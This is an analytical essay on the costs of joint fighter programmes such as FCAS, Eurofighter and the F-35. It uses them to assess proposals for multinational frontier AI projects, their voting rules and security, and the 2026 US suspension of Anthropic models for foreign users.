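Dassault was to lead on the fighter and Airbus on the drones and the cloud, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*. But Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, so if each country had a third of the work, Dassault would be leading a project in which its one partner had two-thirds. Dassault wanted effective control and demanded 80 percent of the project, arguing that it was technically ahead, while the German side held to the equal shares in the existing agreements, according to Portal Obronny's *Koniec programu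 FCAS. Francja ujawnia plany budowy następcy Rafale*.

The companies also quarrelled over intellectual property. Dassault had designed the Rafale, France's current fighter, and had good reason to worry that sharing the expertise it already had with Airbus for FCAS might later help Airbus build a competing aircraft. This is Grieco's problem of relative gains, arising between companies as well as states.

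The air forces did not want the same aircraft either. France needed one that could land on a carrier and carry nuclear missiles, while Germany did not need either capability. Defence24's *France buries FCAS and moves alone on Rafale’s successor* treats this as one of the main reasons for the failure of FCAS. France had left the talks on a European fighter in 1985 after similar disagreements about leadership and design.

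France and Germany gave up on the joint fighter in June 2026. In November Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, said that the companies had failed to agree and that the governments were not responsible. He also admitted that the project's founders had focused too much on ideology and too little on organisation and contracts, which is hard to reconcile with his first point. The governments had named one company as leader but divided the work as if there were no leader, and the companies could not fix that themselves.

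Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026) reports that France now plans a national fighter that can fly conventional missions by 2040. Dassault's chief executive says he could develop it for well below €50 billion. The estimate of more than €100 billion for FCAS also covered the drones and the combat cloud, so the two figures do not show that going alone is cheaper. France may accept partners later, but only if they take the aircraft as France defines it. The United States offered roughly the same terms on the F-35, and it is unclear who would accept them from France.

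Germany has yet to choose a fighter programme. Airbus and seven German companies have proposed a fighter of their own. Berlin is also considering the Global Combat Air Programme, the new aircraft being developed by Britain, Italy and Japan, but Germany would need their consent to join and might have to reopen terms that took them years to settle. Pistorius expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027. Whoever builds them, French and German aircraft will have to exchange data in a war. Work on the combat cloud will continue, and the French and German air force chiefs both want common requirements for it.

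### What sharing adds to the bill

Defence economists use a rule of thumb that the total cost of joint development rises with the square root of the number of partners. If one country would pay D alone, n countries together pay D√n, and each pays D/√n.

| Partners | Total development cost | Each partner pays | Each would pay if sharing added nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 141 | 71 | 50 |
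| 3 | 173 | 58 | 33 |
| 4 | 200 | 50 | 25 |

With four partners, the total is twice the cost of a national programme, so each pays half that cost instead of a quarter. Each new partner still reduces what the others pay, but by less each time. The second reduces the first partner's share by 29% of the cost of a national programme, and the fourth reduces it by only 8%.

The extra cost of joint development comes from duplication and delay. Each partner wants some of the advanced work on the airframe, engine and electronics, and often its own test centre and final assembly line, according to the Economics Observatory's *Global defence spending*. It also notes that joint development may still cost less in total than separate national efforts.

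The rule is only a rough summary of experience, because nobody can compare a joint aircraft with the national one that its partners never built. In a 1974 answer about three joint aircraft, the British minister Ian Gilmour told parliament that such projects did involve extra costs, but that it was "not possible to quantify these precisely" (Hansard, 1974). In the 1980s the defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, argued for what became the Eurofighter by saying that a national programme would cost 15 to 20 percent more, according to an RAF history.

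Britain's National Audit Office, which checks government spending for parliament, has looked at the question several times. Its *Maximising the Benefits of Defence Equipment Co-operation* (2001) argued that how the defence ministry chose and managed joint projects affected how much Britain could gain from them. Economists often credit the office with an estimate that developing the Eurofighter cost its four partners nearly twice what a national programme would have cost, which is almost exactly what the rule predicts. The estimate cannot confirm the rule, however, because it covers only one aircraft and the national programme was hypothetical.

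In 2011 Britain's National Audit Office audited the whole Eurofighter project. The expected cost to Britain of developing and producing the aircraft had risen by 20 percent, to £20.2 billion, while the order had fallen from 232 aircraft to 160, so each one cost about 75 percent more than planned. The auditors partly blamed slow decisions, since all four countries had to agree. They compared the project with its original budget, not with a separate British fighter, which might also have overrun. The end of the Cold War was also a major reason for the smaller order.

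The most systematic evidence comes from the United States, where the partners are branches of the same armed forces. *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?* (Lorell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2013), a study for the research institution RAND, compared four joint aircraft, each developed by several services, with four developed by a single service. Nine years into full development, the estimated cost of buying the joint aircraft had grown by 65 percent on average, compared with 24 percent for the single-service aircraft.

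That is enough to cancel the benefit of sharing. Suppose two services would each spend 1 unit on development and 4 on production, or 10 in all. If they share one design, they pay for development once. Making twice as many aircraft also cuts the production cost of each by about 13 percent, on the assumptions in RAND's *The Department of Defense Should Avoid a Joint Acquisition Approach*, a summary of the study. The joint programme would then cost 1 + 8 × 0.87, or about 8, which is 20 percent less. But if its cost grows by 65 percent, the total is 13.1, compared with 12.4 for separate programmes whose costs grow by 24 percent. To make up the difference over the aircraft's lifetime, the services would have to save more than 10 percent on running costs, and RAND thought they could expect to save about 3 percent at most.

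RAND also compared the F-35 with three hypothetical fighters, one for each service. At the start of full development, the F-35's estimated lifetime cost was 16 percent lower than theirs. Nine years later it was 65 percent higher than theirs, or 37 percent higher if the hypothetical fighters were assumed to have had larger cost overruns. RAND chose most of its assumptions to favour the F-35, which strengthens the result. But it did not investigate why the F-35's estimated running costs had risen so much, and the cause may have had little to do with sharing an aircraft among the services.

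The sample of eight aircraft is small and mixed. The joint group includes the V-22, a new kind of aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. It would probably have been difficult for a single service to develop too. RAND's *Where Commonality Can Work in a Sixth-Gen Fighter* (2015) applies the warning mainly to programmes that try to share as much of the airframe as possible between variants.

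Under the square-root rule, the two services in the example would spend 1.4 on development and 7 on production, for a total of 8.4, well below the 10 they would spend separately. In RAND's data, however, services in joint programs end up spending more than if they had worked separately. The results differ partly because the rule covers only development, while RAND measured growth in the whole purchase cost. Much also depends on how far the partners' needs differ. Lorell and colleagues advise against joint fighters unless the services have "identical, stable requirements", which France and Germany clearly lacked.

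The partners in the Global Combat Air Programme hope to do better than earlier projects by working faster and settling the requirements late, and a witness before the UK Parliament warned against judging the programme by those projects' costs. Most European governments could not afford to develop a fighter alone at either price, so they have to choose between joining a shared project and buying an American aircraft that depends on American updates. Both studies cover the cost of sharing development, but neither estimates the cost of depending on those updates.

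## Proposals for an AI project that includes the leading state, 2023 to 2026

Users of American AI learned in June 2026 that they depend on the US government, much as air forces that fly the F-35 depend on American updates. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration barred all non-Americans from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. To comply, Anthropic suspended both models for every customer.

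Several authors had already proposed that the United States work with other countries to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their designs range from a single laboratory for the whole world to a company whose shares foreigners can buy.

### Racing, haste and sole control

Developers of frontier AI compete to finish first. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) describes companies that want, or say they want, to slow down and spend more on safety, but expect a competitor to overtake them if they try.

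States can face the same pressure. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give the example of superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of such a system if it builds one. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares most about its own survival will then build the system, accepting a 10 percent risk to everybody.

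If the rivals worked in one project, its managers could stop to test a system without losing their lead. They would also answer to several governments, so no single government could easily use AGI to dominate the others or its own citizens. But a project without competitors has nobody outside to check it.

### One lawful developer for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the most sweeping design. MAGIC would be the only institution that could lawfully train models above a set limit on compute, the hardware and processor time used in training. Member states would order cloud companies, which already record the size of the jobs they run, to refuse training runs above the limit. They would also track advanced chips and deny them to non-member states. Any training run above the limit outside MAGIC would be a violation, whatever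 its purpose, as with uranium mines outside the common ownership planned in 1946.

The limit would have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit of 100 units would have to drop to 12.5 after three years to have the same effect. Inspectors would then have to watch many more data centres, including smaller ones.

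Researchers at MAGIC would start with models no more capable than those of 2023 and rebuild them in a form that people could understand and limit. They would move on to stronger systems only after proving the weaker ones safe, and would stop if they could not.

Every country could join, perhaps with the United States and China in the lead. Members would share the benefits equitably, starting with scientific results such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to give to one more country. Members would not automatically see the research. A method for making a small model safer might make a large one more powerful, so MAGIC would check its findings before releasing them, even to researchers in member states.

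Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rule and no rule on military use. Miotti and Wasil, who repeat the proposal in *Taking control* (2023), promise democratic oversight of the most powerful systems, but without a voting rule it is impossible to tell who would exercise it. Hausenloy and colleagues also set aside the question of whether states would agree. Their main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Manufacturers had a substitute for those chemicals, but governments that joined MAGIC would have to give up the most valuable form of the technology until somebody proved it safe.

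### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill starts instead from what the US government might accept. His plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), follows Intelsat in allocating votes in proportion to investment and in making the first agreement temporary.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could join later. MacAskill assumes the United States would refuse China as a founder, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

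Members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10^27 calculations. They would also have to let inspectors check that the model could not take over much of AI research. The draft treaty's rules are closer to a licensing system, although the plan's summary describes them as a ban on frontier training outside the project.

In MacAskill's proposal, the United States would own 52 percent of the project and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. He reserves 10 percent for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained large models without permission or attacked members. Later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but companies and individuals would get no votes.

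A simple majority settles ordinary business, so the United States could decide it alone. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for a list of major decisions:

- which company develops the AI, and what limits apply to the values and loyalties its developers give it
- when to deploy a model, release its weights or pass the intellectual property to a company
- whom to exclude, which outsiders are in good standing and how to enforce the rules
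- any amendment to the treaty.

A separate clause applies the same threshold to the project's safety policy. Budgets are not on the list.

How many allied votes the United States would need for a major decision depends on which shares carry votes:

| Shares that carry votes | Total votes | American share | Votes needed from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders and the reserved 10 | 77 | 67.5% | None |
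| Founders and the 23 for sale, if countries buy them all | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All of these | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

The plan's summary gives the United States 52 percent of the votes, as in the last row. The eight other founders would hold 15 percent between them, so the support of all eight would bring it to 67 percent, just over the threshold. If they held equal shares and one refused, the United States would need votes from elsewhere.

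But the draft treaty allocates votes by ownership. If unsold shares and company shares do not count toward the vote total, the United States alone would have the two-thirds of votes needed to amend the treaty until other countries had bought more than 1 percentage point of the 23 percent of shares for sale. If the reserved shares carry no votes either, other countries would have to buy more than 11 percentage points.

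A second condition in the summary would prevent this by requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, which means the United States and at least five of the other eight. The draft treaty omits this condition, perhaps by oversight, but the condition matters more to the allies than the exact size of the American share.

MacAskill adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have switches that could shut down the data centres. He doubts that Washington would tolerate foreign switches, so he suggests a weaker version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The draft treaty would divide the computing power but includes neither kind of switch.

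Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment and could buy the most advanced chips. Non-members in good standing would get cheap, restricted use of the models and a share of the profits, while other countries would lose all trade in AI. The draft has no peaceful-purposes clause; the closest provision is a promise to countries in good standing that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. The allies' main control over a military model would be the vote on whether to deploy it, which again depends on who holds the shares.

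The founders would replace the treaty within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's members renegotiated when Europe expected better technology to strengthen its bargaining position. The allies in this project might be in a weaker position, because the United States would already have AGI and would no longer need their help to build it.

MacAskill presents this as a tentative sketch, and he writes in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that he has become more hesitant about it. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI will speed up AI research only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make their systems do what people intend.

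### Partners without votes

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks the United States is unlikely to accept a voting system in which others could outvote it. He models his proposal on the F-35 programme. The United States would pay for a very large computing cluster on American soil together with private companies and democratic allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth. The American government would make the decisions after informing or consulting its partners, who could complain or leave.

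The partners would not include China. They would begin with a pilot project and pay for each new generation of chips only if the previous one had gone well. Later the partnership would get the newest chips first, which would give private developers a strong reason to join.

Belfield gives three reasons why the United States might want partners: to share the cost, to secure resources that allies control, and to make the project safer, harder to misuse and less alarming to rivals. He estimates that by 2030 a training run could use 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and that building the data centre would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The United States has less need to share this cost if companies are willing to keep paying, and Belfield notes how much they already invest.

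Allies also control resources the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML supplies essential chip-making machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of electricity. If the United States shut its allies out, they could put these resources into a project of their own. Even if their project was slower, diverting the resources would slow the United States in its competition with China.

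Belfield admits that Washington might not believe this threat to withhold chips, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China. MacAskill replies that such threats may not need to be very credible if the allies ask for little, as they do in his plan.

Belfield thinks partners might also make the project safer. They would want to see and discuss the evidence before a risky step, so a single leader would find it harder to take one alone.

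Users in partner countries could query a model kept in the American cluster, or the partnership could transfer the weights to a licensed body in each country, which would adapt the model to local needs under inspection. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships reactor fuel to power stations. The comparison is too reassuring, because a power station uses up its fuel, while a licensed body could copy the weights repeatedly. His proposal has no peaceful-purposes clause, and he expects the United States to get first access and the largest defence benefit, as it does with the F-35.

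### A cap first, or shares instead

Finke considers a different sequence, in which states first limit the compute anyone may use for training and create a joint project later. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement setting such a limit, and asks what conditions should be met before they relax it. One possible condition, taken from Scher and colleagues (2025), is that a cautious, globally monitored AI project exists.

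Governments could easily check whether the project existed, but its existence would not prove it was safe. If the condition named the United States or China as a necessary member, that country could keep the limit in force by refusing to join. Finke discusses the project only as a condition, so he sets no rules for its votes, results or military use. He prefers to give a new organisation five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the signatories could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

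In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies, rather than a joint state project, develop AGI under rules set by their host government, while investors around the world buy their shares. Foreign shareholders would profit from a company's success, so they would have less reason to fear it. Stock markets and company law already exist, so this design would be the quickest to put into practice.

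Shareholders would have the votes that company law gives them, but the host government would still control exports and military use. Bostrom wants safeguards against a government seizing the company, but the American order of June 2026 only stopped foreigners from using the product. A foreigner with shares in Anthropic would have been in the same position as Iran, which owned part of Eurodif but never received its uranium.

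### More members, more leaks

Every new member adds people who could steal or lose a secret. If nine countries each held a full copy of a model's weights, and each had an independent 3 percent chance of losing it in any year, the chance of at least one loss a year would be about 24 percent. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that secrecy is possible, citing the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The project is an odd example because Soviet spies penetrated it. Belfield considers Klaus Fuchs perhaps the most important of these spies. Fuchs was a British citizen, but several others were American.

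Belfield proposes keeping the cluster in the United States under American guard and relying on allies with whom Washington already shares secret intelligence. He doubts that private companies would be safer. Only the top two levels of RAND's five-level security scale are supposed to stop a determined state, and he wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third. Reaching the top level could require background checks, windowless rooms and a ban on personal phones, which would slow the work and put off some researchers.

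MacAskill would encrypt the weights and divide the key among the founders, using a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through one point. Shamir's method can similarly hide a key in a curve that any six points determine, while any five reveal nothing about the key. If each of the nine founders holds one point, any six can unlock the weights, and a thief would have to steal points from six governments. Extra members can therefore make stored weights harder to steal.

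However, a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them. Encryption also does not protect what researchers know. Belfield's single guarded site deals better with both problems, but it leaves the allies entirely dependent on the host.

### The rival outside

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. Supporters of a race, including those who want a coalition of democracies to run it, believe the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, China and Russia would see the project as a threat to their survival. The United States would gain little if they could steal the project's results, and if they could not, they would have a reason to attack its data centres before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons.

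The authors therefore reject the idea that states are bound to race. They argue that each side would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is greater than 1/9.

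That result depends on how much a state values winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to think its rival was more likely than not to hold back. Supporters of a race value victory highly, so they would need to trust the rival much more.

Belfield replies that a joint project would frighten a rival less than a purely American one, because one leader could not easily win secret support from allies and companies for a surprise attack. The partners would also have to produce risk assessments for each other, and could show edited versions to China. These points address the fear of a surprise attack but not the fear of falling permanently behind. Belfield's partnership would still deny China the best chips, and MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, to put the project decisively ahead.

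MacAskill's offer of shares would give China little protection. With about 17 percent of the world's population, China would receive less than 1 percent of the project from the reserved shares. Even if it also bought all 23 percent for sale, it would be well short of the third of the votes needed to block a major decision.

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the whole argument is weaker if AI changes military power gradually. Rivals could then keep up by developing AI themselves, and would have less reason to strike first.

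### When the project succeeds

Finke warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any one of its members, which gives states a reason not to create it. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a summary of work by Forethought, the research group behind MacAskill's plan, suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI then improved fast enough. It recommends shared control by democracies, temporary arrangements, and benefits and guarantees for countries outside the project. MacAskill expects each member to insist on checks because it fears the others will dominate it.

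Those checks would have to restrain the majority owner, the United States, above all. The plan is easier for the United States to accept because it gives allies influence over only a few decisions and lets the United States run everything else. But American officials would therefore have the data centres, engineers and daily experience needed to carry on alone. If they copied the model's weights and took over the American half of the computers, the allies could switch off their own half but could not take the model back.

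Katzke and Futerman see a similar danger inside the United States, where the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have power that courts and Congress might be unable to limit. Allied governments with a real veto could help limit that power, but allies that could only leave, as in Belfield's partnership, could do little. These allies would have the most influence before the system worked, while the Americans still needed their machines and money.

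### What Washington has offered

The United States has so far offered its allies access to its AI and agreements about supplies, but no share in developing frontier models. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), Pax Silica's members by June 2026 included Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands. These are six of the eight allies that MacAskill wants as founders. They had agreed to cooperate on the inputs that are supposed to give them leverage, without receiving a vote over the models in return.

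The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes a separate American programme, announced at a summit in India in 2026, that offers financing and technical help to countries that import American AI and connects their leading companies to it. The programme makes these countries customers and suppliers rather than co-owners.

The order against Anthropic came shortly before the G7 leaders met at Evian, France, on 15 June. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that officials were worried about cybersecurity at home, used export controls because they were quick to impose, and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. If he is right, the episode is more discouraging for a joint project than a deliberate snub would have been, because allies cannot bargain over a decision made without seriously considering them.

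At a closed lunch on 17 June, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed to Trump and the other leaders that a US-led alliance set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the idea, but the lunch produced no binding decision. Such an alliance would coordinate rules and leave development to the companies.

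The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use restricted American models to strengthen their cyberdefences, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Americans that wider access was in their own interest. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports his argument that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could shut it off at any moment.

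Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic went ahead with a plan to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which reprints an Axios report. Trump explained his view of the allies in an interview: "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot." A leading state that thinks this way values sole possession highly, so its allies would have to offer a great deal to persuade it to share.

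On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, another Pax Silica agreement. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) quotes the declaration's definition of what they must protect, which covers anything that would give a hostile actor "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage". According to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), the signatories will also set up working groups on security, supply chains and AI adoption, and Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission planned to sign a week later. Common security rules would be useful if these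 countries ever shared a model, but the reported terms do not include joint ownership or votes.

American talks with China have been about accidents and misuse. In September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency system for the two governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents. VOA reports that the system was still not working by mid-November and that senior officials relied on direct contact. Trump and Xi Jinping planned to meet on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said the two governments would use the summit to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems.

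Sharing tests would fit Belfield's idea of reassuring a rival without giving it the model, but it would not make China welcome an allied project. When reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all of humanity and that China opposed closed and exclusive groups of countries.

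## Proposals for an AI laboratory of states behind the United States and China, 2018 to 2026

Allies that cannot get a vote over American models could try to build their own. Most plans to do this are called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. In June 2018 Holger Hoos and other European computer scientists launched CLAIRE, an initiative that called for a network of AI research centres around one large shared facility, which they compared to CERN.

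Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took up the idea in 2024 and proposed a CERN-like institution for AI. Many of the plans since then are for "middle powers", meaning states other than the United States and China that have real technical and economic resources.

### What the name covers

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) finds no consistent view of what such an organization should do or what form it should take, and identifies five different concepts of it. It proposes to assess these concepts with Porter's five forces, a tool the economist Michael Porter devised for companies choosing a market. The forces are existing rivals, new entrants, substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers.

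CERN does well on such a test because it has few rivals and physicists have no substitute for its machines. An AI laboratory would have richer rivals from the start. Its users could turn to free models from other developers, and it would have to buy its chips from American companies.

The most ambitious proposal comes from Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a coalition of companies and countries that would start small, grow, and eventually lead the field. Its members would first build chips and data centres secure enough to stop a determined state from stealing a model. They would then agree on a safety plan, train systems well beyond human ability, and distribute smaller versions of them around the world. Security comes first because thieves could otherwise take each advance as soon as the project made it.

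To keep the project's lead, its managers might divide the technical secrets among separate teams so that no one person could give them all away. But they would have to be open about who could change a model's behaviour, and protect staff who exposed a false claim.

He defines the project as one that would work "for civilian rather than military purposes". It would still need help from security agencies, and he suggests that America's National Security Agency might regularly test its defences. He admits that the national security state could capture the project this way, or appear to have done so. The project would also need the leading American companies, and therefore some American consent, which the other plans in this section try to avoid needing.

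### A European institution

In 2024, the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* called for €30 billion to €35 billion over three years for a European version. The Brussels think tank is now called the Centre for Future Generations. In January 2025, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) set out a design for the institution. Its founders would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

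Each country would send a political representative to a member board. A country's share of the votes would depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The European Commission might have a seat to break ties. The board would appoint the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve the largest training projects and releases, but would stay out of daily management. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer politicians to scientists on this board because they expect governments to try to influence the laboratory anyway and want them to do so openly.

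Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians. One would audit whether the laboratory kept to its mission and publish part of its findings. The other would advise on when to train a larger model or release one. The executive director would not control either board, but the member board could overrule both.

The research would take place in two security zones. In the lower one, programme directors would pay universities and companies across Europe to work on a problem for five to seven years. Work with dangerous military or criminal uses would go to the upper zone, where in-house teams would have little outside contact. The two zones would also help with an old dispute over where to put the laboratory, because many countries could host ordinary research while the sensitive work stayed at one site. Partial members could take part only in the lower zone.

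Access to the models would narrow as they became more dangerous:

1. The laboratory would publish its first models for anyone to use.
2. When publication became too risky, it would license the weights to approved companies in return for funding.
3. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the laboratory would keep the weights and let customers use it only through its own service.

Suppose a Portuguese hospital used one model from each stage. It would have its own copy of the first, so nobody could take it back. It might get the second from a licensed company in Lisbon. The third would stop working if the laboratory, or the government that controlled its site, cut the connection. Unlike foreign users of American models, Portugal would have a vote on the board, but the other members could outvote it. Members would therefore be most exposed to hold-up over the models they had most reason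 to want.

The plan has stronger disciplinary rules than most of the older consortia. The board could suspend a member's vote, restrict its access or expel it for passing on technology without permission. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking, a public-private body that EU law already provides for, because it would be faster to set up. The EU's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC, began work in this form ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas a new treaty organisation could take years.

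### The Blueprint's case for a competitive model

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) made a broader proposal in November 2025. It argues that middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers", could together build models that compete with the best. Charles Martinet, who works at Oxford's AI governance centre, was the lead drafter, and Hoos is one of the 29 authors.

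According to the proposals, a country that relies on American or Chinese models risks losing access, exposing its data or paying whatever the supplier asks. If it uses them less to avoid these risks, its economy and armed forces may fall behind. A joint laboratory is supposed to avoid both problems by pooling countries' computing power, researchers and data.

Computing power is the hardest resource to find. According to the Blueprint, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used American chip, while the other six G7 members had 79,000 between them. The gap matters less for training than for serving users. The cost of serving users rises with their number, but a training run costs the same however many people use the result, so the partners could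 share that cost. The Blueprint relies on five planned EU sites, each expected to have more than 100,000 chips by 2027.

On talent, they report that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous, since it includes a Canadian who has spent twenty years at an American company and an American professor in London. It shows how many people the laboratory might approach, but gives little indication of how many would move.

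The case for pooling data is weaker. Most training data is already public, so the partners would mainly share the cost of paying experts to label and check examples. Governments and companies could also add private records.

Abecassis and colleagues leave most of the institution's design to its founders, who would choose the voting rules and decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. They point out that AI companies rely on trade secrets more than patents, so a licence like the one ITER's members give each other would not be enough.

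### What the frontier costs

The Blueprint projects the cost of one leading training run and one leading computing cluster:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The Blueprint projects training costs by taking an estimate of $480 million for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and multiplying it by 2.4 for each later year. It projects cluster costs the same way, starting at $3 billion and multiplying by 1.9. The training figures leave out salaries, and the source of the starting estimates warns that its method has significant limits. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times the Blueprint's figure for that year.

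Even if the projections are right, a laboratory needs more than they cover. A company trains several models a year, runs many experiments that fail, and then has to buy the next cluster.

American companies spend far more. Brookings, a research institution, puts expected capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in 2026 at more than $700 billion, much of it for AI. At that rate, the five companies would spend the cost of the projected 2028 cluster in about eleven days. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because much of their money pays for data centres that serve customers. Still, Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match their spending, and suggests concentrating on regulated and critical uses, where buyers care more about control than price.

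The European budget of €30 billion to €35 billion includes about €25 billion for data centres. That might buy one leading cluster at the Blueprint's price for 2028, though its chips would last only about four years. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the money would cover only a first round of work.

Both plans therefore rely on finding better methods. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models came close to the leading ones at lower cost. Petropoulos and colleagues would put much of the effort into making AI reliable, which they think would also persuade cautious European firms to use it. Abecassis and colleagues argue that further progress may depend more on new algorithms than on larger computing clusters. If they are wrong, members would still get trained engineers and useful data but would remain dependent on foreign models. The Blueprint concedes that only a competitive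 model would reduce that risk.

### Nineteen days without Fable

The Blueprint's warning about lost access was hypothetical until the United States issued an order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order on 12 June 2026 in an "is-informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

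The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out. A US official did confirm that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Americans also lost access to the models because the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. The restriction on Fable 5 remained until the government lifted all the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day, nineteen days after the first letter.

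The US government apparently believed that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards against helping hackers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the demonstration of this method had found only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders had little other evidence.

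As its legal basis, the letter cited a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule meant to keep exports from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners.

The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

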